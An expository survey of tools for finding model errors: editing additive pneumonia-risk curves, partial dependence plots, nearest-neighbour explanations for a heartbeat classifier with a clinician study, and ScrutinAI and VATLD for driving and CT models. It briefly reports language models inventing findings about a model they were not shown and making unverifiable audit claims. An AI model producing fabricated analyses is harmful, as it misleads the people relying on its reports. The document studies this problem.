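Redrawing the curve does not change the data behind it. Suppose 8% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home. The original model predicts a risk of about 8%. Setting the asthma effect to zero raises the prediction for an otherwise average patient to about 11%, still less than half the risk of sending that patient home. The edit also removes the visible sign of the problem, so a doctor who looks at the flat curve a year later has no reason to ask about it.

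The confounding goes beyond asthma. Everyone in the dataset was an inpatient, so all the curves describe the risk of dying under hospital care, but the project needed the risk of dying at home. The asthma problem was easy to spot because treatment had made asthma appear to lower the risk. If treatment had only made a dangerous condition look moderately dangerous, the curve would have seemed plausible and nobody would have edited it.

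Caruana and colleagues reply that withholding care from patients to collect unbiased data is usually unethical, so developers have to use the data they have and correct the problems they can recognise. Removing the asthma input and retraining could be worse than editing, because correlated inputs such as wheezing might then take over part of the pattern, and no single curve would show it. If asthma stays in the model during training, its own curve can absorb much of the effect, and an expert can then change that curve. Wang and colleagues describe setting asthma's contribution to zero as a conservative first step and say that any further change would need more experiments. GAM Changer's edit history can also record why the curve is flat, which helps the next doctor only if they read it.

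Editing an additive model is also precise, since redrawing part of a curve changes the predictions only for patients in that part. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), which applies the method to storm clouds in satellite images, contrasts this with black-box models, which developers must retrain with no guarantee that the change will have the effect they want. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) applies expert editing to a model of how ground slides sideways in earthquakes.

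Neural networks are harder to repair. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), Liu and Yang asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to correct a small clinical network that underestimated one group's risk by 1.61 log-odds. When Astra had to find the group itself without a calculation tool, it chose the wrong one in all three runs. When Liu and Yang named the group and stated a tolerance, Astra reduced the bias to between 0.20 and 0.37 but also shifted other patients' scores by 0.07 to 0.09 on average.

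These are good reasons to edit the asthma curve, but they do not show that the edited model is safe for deciding who goes home. Showing that would require evidence about patients who stayed at home, which this dataset cannot provide.

### Partial dependence, for models without curves

If a model has no curves of its own, a program can calculate a substitute called partial dependence. To find the value for age 85, it takes every patient in the dataset, changes the age to 85, leaves everything else alone and averages the model's predictions:

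PD(v) = (1/N) × Σ pred(patient i with the chosen input set to v)

Repeating this for other ages gives a curve. *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (2016) describes Prospector, a program by Krause and colleagues that makes the technique interactive. Prospector draws the partial dependence of each input as a coloured bar, with a circle marking the current patient's value. The user can edit that value, as in the What-If Tool, and Prospector can also suggest changes that would have a large effect. Such a plot for asthma could have revealed the pattern in the 1990s neural networks if somebody had thought to look at it.

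The method can mislead when inputs are correlated, because it may create patients who cannot exist. Suppose a dataset has 100 patients, ten of whom are pregnant and under 45. To calculate the value for age 85, the program changes every patient's age to 85 and averages the model's predictions, which means including ten pregnant 85-year-olds. The training data contained no one like them, so the model's predictions for them could be almost anything. If it predicts a risk of 80% for these ten and 20% for the other 90, the plot shows 26% at age 85, although the prediction for every realistic 85-year-old is 20%. A doctor might then suspect a problem with elderly patients that does not exist, and an error in the other direction could hide a real problem.

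If the plot instead averaged the predictions only for real patients aged about 85, it would attribute to age the effects of other ways these patients differ from younger ones, such as their other illnesses. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) proposes accumulated local effects plots to avoid both problems. The program divides the ages into short intervals and calculates how much the prediction for each patient changes between the two ends of that patient's interval. A pregnant 30-year-old might be treated as 29 or 31, but never as 85. The program then averages the changes within each interval and adds up the averages from one interval to the next.

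Averages can also hide opposite effects. In Caruana's pneumonia model, the predicted risk rises with age for people without cancer, but among cancer patients it is highest for the youngest. A single partial dependence curve for age averages the two patterns, so it mostly reflects the larger group. *FINCH* (2025), which presents a tool for showing how several inputs act together, points out that Prospector cannot display interactions among many inputs. For an additive model without pairwise terms, partial dependence in log-odds reproduces the model's own curve, even when the average includes patients with impossible combinations of inputs.

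### Language models as readers of curves

Since inspecting curves takes experts hours, Lengerich and colleagues tried using GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, for a first pass. They converted each curve of a newly trained pneumonia model into a text list of intervals and heights, then prompted GPT-4 to describe it and point out anything surprising, and finally to produce a ranked list covering the whole model. GPT-4 flagged impossible negative values for albumin, a blood protein. It also flagged a drop in risk at very high levels of creatinine, which usually indicate kidney trouble, and suggested that these patients might have received more aggressive care. Its final list of six inputs did not include asthma.

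GPT-4 also miscalculated the average risk of an 82-year-old, though Lengerich and colleagues call its answer correct. It found the correct height of 0.29 on the curve but converted it to a 57.2% chance of death without adding the baseline of −2.105. Including the baseline gives a risk of about 14%.

Language models can also report surprising findings from memory rather than from the curves of the model in question. When Lengerich and colleagues told the older GPT-3.5 about a pneumonia model without showing it any curves, it invented five surprising findings, including a lower death rate among smokers. GPT-4 replied that it had no model to examine. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024), Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 was reading the curves by swapping the values for men and women in a model of survival on the Titanic. GPT-4 correctly reported that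 being male improved the chance of survival in the altered model, and called this counterintuitive. It also read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves, while GPT-3.5 read 3 values correctly and found the largest jump in 9 curves.

By 2026, language models could audit a model without seeing its curves. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone*, trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made 24 altered copies, each with one planted flaw. The flaw was either a group whose risk the model underestimated, an implausible step, or a risk factor whose effect was reversed. The model underestimated risk in these groups by 1 log-odds, which would lower a 21.5% risk of death to 9%. GPT-6 Astra could only submit made-up patients and receive predictions. It examined each copy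 three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, nearly always listing it first.

The reversed risk factors are the flaws most similar to the asthma error. Astra found seven of the eight in every run and missed the one with the smallest effect. However, the flaws were fairly large, and the prompt named the three kinds to look for. A script written to detect those kinds found all 24 flaws.

Astra also reported many problems that were minor or absent. Of the 1,089 reports Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the pair's test. Most of the failed reports described real but small steps in the model, but 15% of all checkable reports matched nothing Liu and Yang could find in it. A person would still have to sort through the list, although a program could first check each report by querying the model.

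Liu and Yang also checked whether unexpected relationships in the unaltered models held for patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% of Astra's 601 relationships held, compared with 6% of random pairs. This check is useful for filtering out noise, but the asthma pattern would probably pass it, because later patients with asthma would also have gone to intensive care. A language model can suggest treatment as the explanation, as GPT-4 did for creatinine, but confirming it requires records of the patients' care or a doctor who was there.

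## Heartbeat classification and editing the input

The pneumonia model had 46 named inputs, so a doctor could read a curve for each one. A recorded heartbeat is a list of nearly 200 voltages, and doctors have no opinion on how any single voltage should affect a diagnosis. But they do know what a heartbeat should look like. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022) built an interface that uses this knowledge. It shows a doctor heartbeats from the training data that are similar to the one being classified, and lets the doctor reshape that heartbeat and run the model again.

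An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A normal beat starts with a small bump from the upper chambers, called the P wave. A tall, narrow spike called the QRS complex follows as the lower chambers, or ventricles, contract, and a rounded T wave appears as they recover. The model sorts single beats into four classes: normal, supraventricular ectopic (starting too early, from a point above the ventricles), ventricular ectopic (starting in the ventricles) and fusion (a normal and a ventricular beat at once). Both kinds of ectopic beat can come early, so doctors often distinguish them by shape. According to *DeepArrhythmia* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), ventricular beats typically have a wide, distorted QRS complex, while supraventricular beats look more like the normal beats around them.

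The data come from 48 half-hour recordings of 47 patients, made by a Boston hospital laboratory between 1975 and 1979. Two cardiologists labelled each recording independently and then settled their disagreements (Silva, Silva and colleagues, *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification*, 2025). Suresh's team copied a neural network from *ECG Heartbeat Classification* (Kachuee, Fazeli and Sarrafzadeh, 2018) and trained it on 81,123 beats. It classified 98.3% of 20,284 test beats correctly. The class sizes below come from *ECG beat classification using machine learning and pre-trained convolutional neural networks* (2022), which uses the same public files, and the error counts are calculated from the accuracies.

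| Class | Test beats | Accuracy | Errors (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 18,118 | 99.6% | 72 |
| Supraventricular ectopic | 556 | 70.5% | 164 |
| Ventricular ectopic | 1,448 | 95.7% | 62 |
| Fusion | 162 | 70.4% | 48 |
| Total | 20,284 | 98.3% | 346 |

Supraventricular and fusion beats make up 3.5% of the test set and about 61% of the errors. A doctor can't set these beats aside for extra care, because the doctor is using the model to find out which class a new beat belongs to. The doctor needs some other sign that a prediction is unreliable.

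### One heartbeat and its fifty neighbours

The network's last hidden layer turns each beat into an embedding of 32 numbers. To find training beats similar to a new beat x, the program calculates the distance to each training beat xᵢ:

d(x, xᵢ) = √( Σⱼ (hⱼ(x) − hⱼ(xᵢ))² )

where hⱼ is the j-th of the 32 numbers. It keeps the 50 nearest beats, and their most common label becomes the prediction. Suresh's team took this method from a 1999 paper by Caruana, who later led the work on the pneumonia curves, and others.

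A bar chart shows how many of the 50 neighbours belong to each class. A row of dots below the waveforms represents the neighbours, nearest first, coloured by class. When the doctor selects some of the dots, the program draws those heartbeats on top of one another. If they nearly coincide, the model has found a consistent group. If they differ widely, either the training data contain few beats like the input or the model has learned the wrong features.

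For one beat in the paper, 30 neighbours are supraventricular and 20 are normal, so the prediction is supraventricular, but with considerable doubt. Three of the nearest 15 are normal but have much the same shape as the supraventricular beats and the new beat. The normal beats at the far end of the row have a higher T wave. A doctor might conclude that the model's uncertainty is partly about whether the new beat has a significant T wave. If the doctor can see that the T wave is low, supraventricular is the more convincing answer. Otherwise the doctor can ask a colleague or order more tests.

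The doctor can test such an explanation in the editor by amplifying, dampening, stretching or compressing the whole beat or a selected part of it. The team chose these operations with a cardiologist. In this example, the doctor could amplify the T wave and rerun the model. If the explanation is right, more of the neighbours should be normal. If the neighbours stay the same, the model is probably responding to something else. If a tiny edit reverses the prediction, the doctor has a reason not to rely on it.

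Suresh and colleagues report a similar edit, though not that one. The model had classified a narrow beat as supraventricular. Narrowness is one indicator of such beats, so a doctor might suspect that it was the reason. When the researchers stretched the beat, more of its neighbours were normal, as expected if the doctor were right.

### The study with doctors

The team recruited 11 physicians and three fourth-year medical students through personal and professional contacts. Each participant used three interfaces during a video call, which lasted 52 minutes on average. The baseline interface showed the predicted class and its probability, and highlighted the parts of the waveform that mattered most according to LIME, a common method for estimating feature importance. Another interface showed the neighbours without the editor, and the third included both. Participants used the first two in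 random order and always used the third last.

Each interface came with 12 beats, three from each class, and the model was wrong on four of them. The researchers told participants that the model performed well overall and asked them to imagine that their workplace had adopted it. Participants then thought aloud as they classified each beat and considered the model's output. The main measure was how often they agreed with the model.

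| | Baseline | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when the model was right | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

With the baseline, participants accepted wrong predictions more often than right ones. One physician began to call a beat abnormal, then added "well actually seeing that the machine thinks normal" and found features to justify that answer. Seven of the 14 participants talked themselves out of a correct first impression in this way. The highlighting helped little because it marked part of the beat without explaining what mattered there. One student asked, "is it looking at the height of this, is it looking at width?" Such highlighting is still common, and a recent review, *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, reports that clinicians find it somewhat helpful, mainly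 as reassurance.

Participants could use the neighbours to question the model's prediction. In one case most neighbours were normal, but a physician noticed that "the normal ones don't look so similar" because they had a P wave and the new beat did not. The physician chose supraventricular, which was correct. Another participant saw ventricular neighbours around a fusion beat and found this reasonable, since a fusion beat is partly ventricular. All 14 participants said they gave the prediction less weight when the overlaid heartbeats varied a lot.

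The drop from 73% to 48% is large for such a small study. Suresh and colleagues report no significance test, but the gap is more than twice its standard error, assuming the two sets of answers are independent. Still, the comparison rests on four wrong predictions per interface, and the beats seem to have differed between interfaces, so the baseline's errors may have been harder to spot. Participants who declined to agree with the model had not necessarily found the right answer, and often just wanted more information about the patient. The model was wrong on a third of the study's beats, compared with less than 2% of the test set, so the study does not show how alert a doctor would stay after fifty correct predictions in a row.

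The editor did not further reduce participants' agreement with wrong predictions. Ten participants used it to test an idea about the model, and six made small changes to see whether the prediction was stable. Five sometimes could not explain the model's response, typically when an edit that should have produced an abnormal beat increased the number of normal neighbours instead. The students often had no hypothesis to test and thought someone with more experience might have one.

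### Single predictions, not regions

Participants mostly judged one beat at a time, which is what Suresh's team designed the interface for. One student came closest to describing a region. After seeing a small edit change the model's classification of a beat from supraventricular to normal, the student began to doubt that the model was "good at telling those apart". The doubt was justified, since the model misclassifies about 30% of supraventricular beats. But the student had seen only a few examples, and the interface has no way to collect all the similar beats and calculate an error rate.

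Participants also did not work out during the sessions why the model was weak there, although they understood when the researchers explained it afterwards. Only 2.7% of the examples are supraventricular, so the model had little to learn from and often could not find 50 good neighbours. Suresh and colleagues conclude that users should learn about the make-up of the training data before they start.

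Participants noticed a problem with the labels. Some neighbours looked almost identical but belonged to different classes, and one physician asked why the cardiologists had called certain odd-looking beats normal. The cardiologists had seen the beats before and after each one, while the model receives only a single beat. Training on isolated beats cannot recover that information. Li and colleagues instead give their model ten seconds of signal at a time. Suresh's team acknowledges that doctors normally read a strip of beats from several electrodes, but says the simplification affected the baseline equally.

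### When the neighbours agree and the model is wrong

The neighbours are similar according to the model the doctor is trying to check. If the network has never learned to detect P waves, beats with and without them will be close together in its embedding. The doctor may notice the difference in the waveforms, as the physician in the study did, but only by looking closely. Participants typically didn't use the editor when the neighbours were consistent, so both checks could miss a confident error.

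The row of dots also shows only the order of the neighbours. The designers left out the distances because they would mean nothing to a doctor and because the dots overlapped in prototypes. A beat unlike anything in the training data still gets 50 neighbours, and the nearest appears where a near-perfect match would. Berger's engine program had a similar weakness, since its nearest known runs could be far away. Suresh and colleagues note that a similarity measure designed for the application could replace the network's own. Researchers can also compare a model's similarity measure with doctors' judgments. For *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2025), which classifies brain recordings by their nearest neighbours, five physicians ranked candidate recordings by their similarity to each of 100 inputs.

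A more serious problem probably lies in the test data. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ECG Heartbeat classification using deep transfer learning with Convolutional Neural Network*, distinguish two ways of dividing these recordings. A random split by heartbeat can put beats from one patient in both the training and the test set. A split by patient keeps them apart. They rebuilt Kachuee's network and tried both:

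| | Random split | Split by patient |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 93.1% | 81.2% |
| Supraventricular beats found | 82.6% | 0% |
| Fusion beats found | 93.8% | 1.3% |

The split by patient also left fewer supraventricular beats for training (944 instead of 2,223), which may explain part of the drop.

Sources disagree about whether the public files are split by patient or at random. *ECG beat classification using machine learning and pre-trained convolutional neural networks* states that the test patients are separate. But the test set contains almost exactly 20% of the beats in every class, which would be very unlikely in a split by patient, since there are only 47 patients and their arrhythmias differ. The standard split by patient, for example, puts 66% of the supraventricular beats in the test set but only 49% of the normal ones. The class sizes in Cao and colleagues' random split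 also match Suresh's to within one beat.

If the split was random, many of the reassuring neighbours in the study may have come from the same patient as the new beat, perhaps seconds away in the same recording. A doctor using the system on a new patient would not have neighbours from that patient. New patients could then be an unsafe region that covers nearly all real use, and neither the 98.3% accuracy nor the display would reveal this. Labelling each neighbour with a patient number would have shown the overlap.

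### What an edit can establish

Some edits produce signals that no heart would. Kachuee's preprocessing scales the voltages in each ten-second window to between 0 and 1, cuts out each beat at 1.2 times the typical interval between beats, and fills the rest of the list with zeros. Amplifying the tallest peak can therefore push it above any value in the training data, unless the editor rescales the signal. Stretching the whole beat widens the QRS complex but also makes the heart rate look slower, so the doctor can't tell which change the model responded to. Stretching only the QRS complex better isolates the effect of its width.

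Tools that let doctors change a patient's measurements can produce combinations of values that no patient could have, just as partial dependence can. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) warns designers of these tools to consider correlations between measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure.

Even a realistic edit can mislead if the user's expectation is wrong. One physician in Suresh's study was unsure about a beat that the model had classified as ventricular. The physician thought it was a little narrow, "which is partly what ventricular means", and predicted that stretching it would change the classification to normal. It did, and the physician became more confident in both the model and the diagnosis. But ventricular beats typically have a wide QRS complex, as another participant pointed out. The physician may have meant the length of the whole beat.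 If not, the model's output matched a mistaken expectation, and the physician took the match as evidence that the model was right.

An edit also tests only one beat. To learn whether narrow beats in general are a problem, someone would have to apply the same edit to hundreds of beats from different patients and count how often the prediction changed. Suresh and colleagues do propose some automation, though their reason is that participants found the range of possible edits too open-ended. A program could search for small edits that change the prediction, and the doctor could then pick out the medically meaningful ones and explore from there.

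### Later studies of clinicians

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. The system plots a patient's predicted risk over successive visits and lists the measurements behind it. Clinicians can inspect these but cannot edit them. Each participant assessed five patients with AICare and five without, including some for whom the model was wrong.

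In screen recordings of 12 participants, the nine senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve 2.13 times on average, compared with 0.60 for the three juniors. The team analysed accuracy for eight participants, who were right 72.5% of the time with AICare and 62.5% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.619). The model alone was right on 80% of those patients. Across the full study, clinicians' confidence rose significantly, which is a concern when accuracy has not clearly improved.

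Evidence shown beside a prediction can also make errors more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined cases in which physicians and a language model initially gave different answers. When the model's answer came with a citation that physicians judged to support it, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time instead of 34%, but resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. Suresh's neighbours made wrong predictions less persuasive, possibly because neighbours from mixed classes include evidence against the prediction. Fifty neighbours with the same wrong label would offer no such evidence, and might mislead a doctor as the citations did.

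## Missed pedestrians in labelled driving scenes

The doctors in the heartbeat study could examine one beat closely but could not collect all the beats like it. With detailed metadata, an analyst can collect similar cases. In *ScrutinAI*, Haedecke, Mock and Akila (2022) describe a visual analytics program for doing this and use it to check a model that detects pedestrians in city traffic. KI Absicherung, a German research project on safe AI for automated driving, generated the images by computer, so the metadata include facts that would be hard to collect on a real street, such as how many pixels of each pedestrian are visible.

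### What counts as a miss

The model is a modified version of SSD, a neural network that finds objects in an image in a single pass. For each pedestrian it finds, it outputs a rectangle, called a bounding box, and a confidence score from 0 to 1. The evaluation ignores boxes that score below a chosen threshold and compares the rest with the correct boxes. The usual measure of a match is intersection over union:

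IoU = area that both boxes share / total area that they cover together

Most benchmarks require an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 to match a predicted box to a labelled pedestrian. A pedestrian without a matching box is a false negative, or miss, and a predicted box without a matching pedestrian is a false positive.

A pedestrian counted as missed may still have been detected. Smajić (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, a thesis from the same project, notes that a model may find a half-hidden person but misjudge where the body ends. Strict matching then counts both a miss and a false positive for the same person, so Smajić accepts an IoU of 0.25 as a match.

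Some misses are also more dangerous than others. The project's metadata give each pedestrian a safety category, and category 1 is for those whom it is most dangerous to miss, because they are close to the car. Haedecke and colleagues do not give the exact boundary, but other researchers on the project derived theirs from stopping distances. Smajić counts pedestrians within 50 metres as safety-relevant, since a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 40 metres to stop normally and 27.5 in an emergency. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, assume a speed v of 30 km/h (8.33 m/s), a friction coefficient μ of 0.3 and a processing time t of 0.4 seconds:

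distance = 2 + 4 + v²/(2μg) + vt ≈ 2 + 4 + 12 + 4 = 22 metres

Here g is gravitational acceleration, 2 is a margin, and 4 is the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car. They round the last two terms up. A person 1.7 metres tall at that distance is about 190 pixels tall in their images, so they treat clearly visible pedestrians at least that many pixels tall as the safety-critical foreground.

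### Forty pedestrians in plain view

ScrutinAI loads the metadata and the model's stored predictions. The analyst types a query to select rows of the table. Histograms show how the selected pedestrians are distributed over one property, and the analyst can split each bar by another. Scatter plots show how two properties vary together. Linked brushing connects these views to the images, on which the program can draw the model's boxes. The analyst can also move the confidence threshold and see how the metrics change. Pointing at a pedestrian shows an identifier for that type of figure in the simulation, which helps reveal oddities in the data, such as a hat that only one or two figures wear.

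Some earlier tools for driving models get such properties from learned embeddings. Haedecke and colleagues preferred a table of human-defined properties because they consider it more robust and an analyst can understand it directly.

In the paper's walk-through, the analyst searched for category 1 pedestrians whom the model had missed and the metadata listed as unoccluded. The search returned 40 pedestrians, apparently all close to the car and in plain view.

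The analyst suspected that position in the image mattered and plotted the horizontal coordinate of each missed pedestrian. All but four were at the edges. The analyst then opened those images and found that most of these pedestrians were barely visible because the image border cut off the rest of their bodies.

The next plot showed each pedestrian's horizontal position against their number of visible pixels. People barely in the frame have few visible pixels, so the plot separated them from people fully in it. It showed that the model had also missed some large pedestrians, including one in the middle of an image. The analyst drew a box around these points to bring up the pictures. The model had missed the large pedestrian in the middle even though it had detected others who were sitting in a tree or hiding behind one.

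### A weak model or an unfair label

Missing a large person in the middle of the picture is a weakness of the model, since the image shows enough of the person to detect them. The misses at the edges, where only a sliver of the person is visible, point to a fault in the labelling rule. The rule put these pedestrians in the most critical category, so the evaluation penalised the model heavily for missing people it could hardly have found. Developers who treated all 40 misses as weaknesses of the model might have spent their time training it to detect these slivers.

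The query could not separate these problems because all 40 rows had the same values in the three columns it used. The analyst had to look at the pictures and know what a detector can reasonably find in a single camera frame. It also helped to know what the rule's writers meant by "unoccluded". In this dataset, a pedestrian could be unoccluded even if most of the body was outside the image. Feifel and colleagues count the part beyond the border as occluded, so with their definition the same query would probably have left out most of the pedestrians at the edges.

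Deciding what to do about the label also takes knowledge of driving. A person at the edge of the picture may be standing right beside the front wheel, so they can be in danger even if the camera shows only a shoulder. Taking such people out of category 1 makes the detector's score fairer, but the car still needs another way to keep track of them, such as a side camera or a record of earlier frames.

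Haedecke and colleagues reported both findings to the developers responsible for the data, the metrics and the model. They write that this led to improvements in the project's next release, but they do not say what the developers changed or compare miss rates before and after.

A labelling rule can also err in the opposite direction. Feifel and colleagues studied CityPersons, a set of real photographs from German cities. Researchers most often benchmark detectors on the subset of pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. In one scene, these criteria exclude a person standing directly in front of the car. Most of the people who qualify are in the background, where a miss matters less. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors of four designs. The design with the second-best benchmark score came last when they measured misses in the foreground against false detections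 unrelated to any pedestrian.

Hagn and Grau (2022), in *Validation of Pedestrian Detectors by Classification of Visual Detection Impairing Factors*, automated part of this kind of analysis, although Haedecke and colleagues hold that an algorithm cannot automate it. Hagn and Grau trained a classifier that considers only visual conditions such as occlusion and contrast, and used it to find pedestrians who should have been detectable but whom the detector missed. On two sets of real photographs, this exposed biases related to pose, ethnicity and location. Their method addresses whether the picture or the model caused a miss, a question the ScrutinAI analyst answered by eye.

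### Forty out of how many?

The 40 misses do not give a failure rate, because the query selected only failures. For any group of pedestrians A,

miss rate in A = missed in A / (missed in A + detected in A)

For this query, the denominator is the number of unoccluded category 1 pedestrians in the dataset, whether or not the model found them. Haedecke and colleagues do not report this number. If there were 400, the model missed 10% of them, which would be alarming, but with 40,000 the share would be 0.1%.

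The same gap affects the comparison between the edges and the rest of the image. The edges account for 36 of the 40 misses (90%), but this share is not the risk that the model misses a pedestrian there. The table combines the actual miss counts with three invented sets of totals.

| Pedestrians at the edges | Pedestrians elsewhere | Miss rate at the edges (36 missed) | Miss rate elsewhere (4 missed) |
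|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 400 | 30% | 1% |
| 360 | 40 | 10% | 10% |
| 3,600 | 40 | 1% | 10% |

Depending on the totals, the miss rate at the edges could be thirty times that in the rest of the image, the same, or a tenth of it. The finding about large pedestrians has the same problem. A few misses among 20 large pedestrians would suggest an unsafe region, while a few among 5,000 might be no worse than the model's average.

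An analyst could get the missing numbers from ScrutinAI by removing the condition "false negative" from the query and splitting the histogram of visible pixels by detection outcome. Each bar would then show the misses and detections for pedestrians of that size.

The miss rate also depends on the confidence threshold. When Feifel and colleagues set it as low as 0.01, none of their 44 detectors missed more than one of the 348 foreground pedestrians (0.29%). But a low threshold lets through more false detections, which would create a different danger if the car braked for them. At the threshold that minimised its foreground misses, even the best detector produced about one false detection unrelated to any pedestrian for every two images.

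### Rates from the same project

Smajić calculated miss rates for six detectors on 145,518 synthetic test images from the project. The SSD-based detector missed 32% of the safety-relevant pedestrians, while the other five missed between 11% and 15%. The ScrutinAI study also used a version of SSD, an intermediate one that the project was still developing, so some of its misses may not generalize to better detectors.

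The thesis supports the view that pedestrians at the edges of an image are hard to detect. When the image border cut off part of a person, detection rates fell by about 20% for single-pass models such as SSD and about 10% for two-stage models.

The evidence on pedestrians who appear large in the image is mixed. On the synthetic images, the detectors did worse on people very close to the camera, which fits what the ScrutinAI analyst saw. On the real CityPersons photographs, they did best on the people closest to the camera. The weakness may therefore come from the synthetic data. Smajić notes that very few pedestrians in the training images had many visible pixels, so the models had few such examples to learn from. People close to the camera are also more likely to be partly outside the frame, which could account for some of the drop in performance.

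In *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022) report on the same experiments and warn against explaining a miss from a single image. One scene may combine crowding, poor contrast and an unusual posture, with no way to tell how much each contributed. They recommend measuring each factor over the whole dataset and accept it as a cause only if the effect does not come from a shortage of training examples. The missed pedestrian in the middle of the image would need the same analysis, because the person's size, their clothes or the background could explain the miss.

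Even with complete data, people may read the graphs differently. Of the 21 factors in these experiments, Smajić's thesis lists 16 as limiting performance and the conference paper lists nine. They differ, for example, on whether being cut off by the image border limits performance.

### How much the walk-through shows

Both findings come from one walk-through by the program's developers, with no comparison group using, for example, a spreadsheet and a folder of images. Once the query had reduced the data to 40 pedestrians, somebody could have opened all the pictures in a few minutes and would probably have noticed the same things. The plots would be more useful with 4,000 misses. Haedecke, Mock and Akila (2023) published a longer journal article, also titled *ScrutinAI*, that includes two pedestrian case studies and a feature that retrieves similar images.

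The method also depends on what the metadata contain. *SynPeDS* (2022), which introduces a synthetic pedestrian dataset from the project, cautions that the data may be incomplete or biased, although the designers built some scenarios to cover conditions that matter for safety. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) uses another model to generate metadata for real driving images.

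### When radiologists disagree

For the synthetic scenes, the simulation provided every pedestrian's location, and only the safety category was open to dispute. In medicine, the basic label can be uncertain too. In *Using ScrutinAI for visual inspection of DNN performance*, Görge, Haedecke and Mock (2023) examined a model that detects bleeding inside the skull on CT scans and classifies its type. They used disagreement among radiologists to judge which of the model's apparent errors were real.

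The model was trained on a large public collection labelled by 60 radiologists. It was tested on 490 scans from a different collection, each labelled by three senior radiologists with 8, 12 and 20 years of experience. Görge and colleagues added a fourth set of labels, which combined the opinions of three less experienced neuroradiologists, and treated it as if it came from a fourth radiologist.

ScrutinAI lets the analyst choose which column counts as the correct answer and then recalculates the metrics. The model's accuracy was 92.4% when measured against the labels of the fourth radiologist, who reported bleeding in 217 scans, and 88% against those of the third, who reported it in 193. The predictions were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the labels.

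Görge and colleagues then grouped the scans by how many of the four radiologists had reported bleeding. The detection rates below follow from their counts. (For the last two rows, the paper prints 61% and 44%, which do not match.)

| Radiologists reporting bleeding | Scans | Model reported bleeding | Model did not | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 161 | 155 | 6 | 96% |
| Three | 37 | 25 | 12 | 68% |
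| Two | 28 | 11 | 17 | 39% |
| One | 25 | 3 | 22 | 12% |

In 57 scans, at least one radiologist reported bleeding and the model did not. All four radiologists reported it in only six of these scans. Those six are the clearest candidates for model errors, and because this study includes the denominator, they give a miss rate of 3.7%. In 22 of the others, three of the four radiologists agreed with the model.

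However, agreement among radiologists does not prove that they are right. A radiologist who is alone in reporting bleeding may have mistaken an artefact for blood, or may have noticed a faint bleed that the others missed. Görge and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which. If the bleeding was real, the model and the radiologists may struggle with the same scans because the blood is hard to see. Faint bleeds could then be an unsafe region, and leaving the disputed scans out of the evaluation would hide it.

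Epidural bleeding lies between the skull and the brain's tough outer membrane, and subdural bleeding lies just beneath that membrane. The model identified epidural bleeding in only one of the 13 scans labelled with it. Görge and colleagues opened an example in which a heatmap showed that the model had responded to the right area but classified the bleeding as subdural. They switched the prediction column to "subdural" and found that the model had predicted this type for 11 of the 13 scans. They concluded that it had not learned to tell the two types apart, possibly because the training data contained few epidural cases.

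The figure of 11 probably overstates how often the model confused epidural with subdural bleeding. Only seven of the 13 scans had an epidural label without a subdural one, so "subdural" was apparently also correct for the other six. The model's answer therefore contradicted the label in at least five scans. In four of the seven, at least one radiologist had also reported subdural bleeding, so there may be as few as one scan in which the model called the bleeding subdural and no radiologist did. Even if subdural bleeding was also present, the model still failed to report epidural bleeding in 12 of the 13 scans.

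## Driving models when nobody has labelled the scenes

The ScrutinAI analyst could search a simulator's metadata, but photographs of real streets usually come with very little metadata. Labelling thousands of images by hand is expensive, and people can only label properties that somebody has thought of.

In *VATLD*, Gou, Zou and colleagues (2020) at Bosch, a car-parts supplier, let a program learn the properties from the images. They spent a year developing the program with four experts who test automated driving functions. The detector was a version of SSD, the type of network in the ScrutinAI study. Its data came from a public set of street scenes, with 5,093 images for training and 8,334 for testing.

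### Learning dimensions from pictures of traffic lights

VATLD cuts the traffic lights out of the training images, scales each one to 64 by 64 pixels and trains a variational autoencoder on these crops. This is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses a crop into 32 numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from them. Training minimises

L = pixel error + γ|KL − C| + μ × colour error + ν × feature error

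where γ, μ and ν are weights. The pixel error compares the rebuilt picture with the original. KL measures how much information the 32 numbers carry, and holding it near a limit C encourages each number to control a separate visual property. The last two terms use a separate colour classifier to check that a rebuilt red light still looks red and realistic.

The 32 dimensions are unlabelled, so VATLD helps a person name each one by sorting the lights along it into bins and showing a blend of five random crops from each bin. If the blends run from dark to bright, the person can call the dimension brightness. A bar for each bin shows how many lights it contains and is coloured by the detector's median confidence. A grey area behind the bars shows how common such lights were in training.

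Another view arranges thousands of lights on a map and shows one typical crop in each cell. The user can choose any two dimensions as the axes, so a light's position can have a meaning that it lacks on many embedding maps. When the user outlines an area of low confidence, the program ranks the dimensions by how well they separate those lights from the rest.

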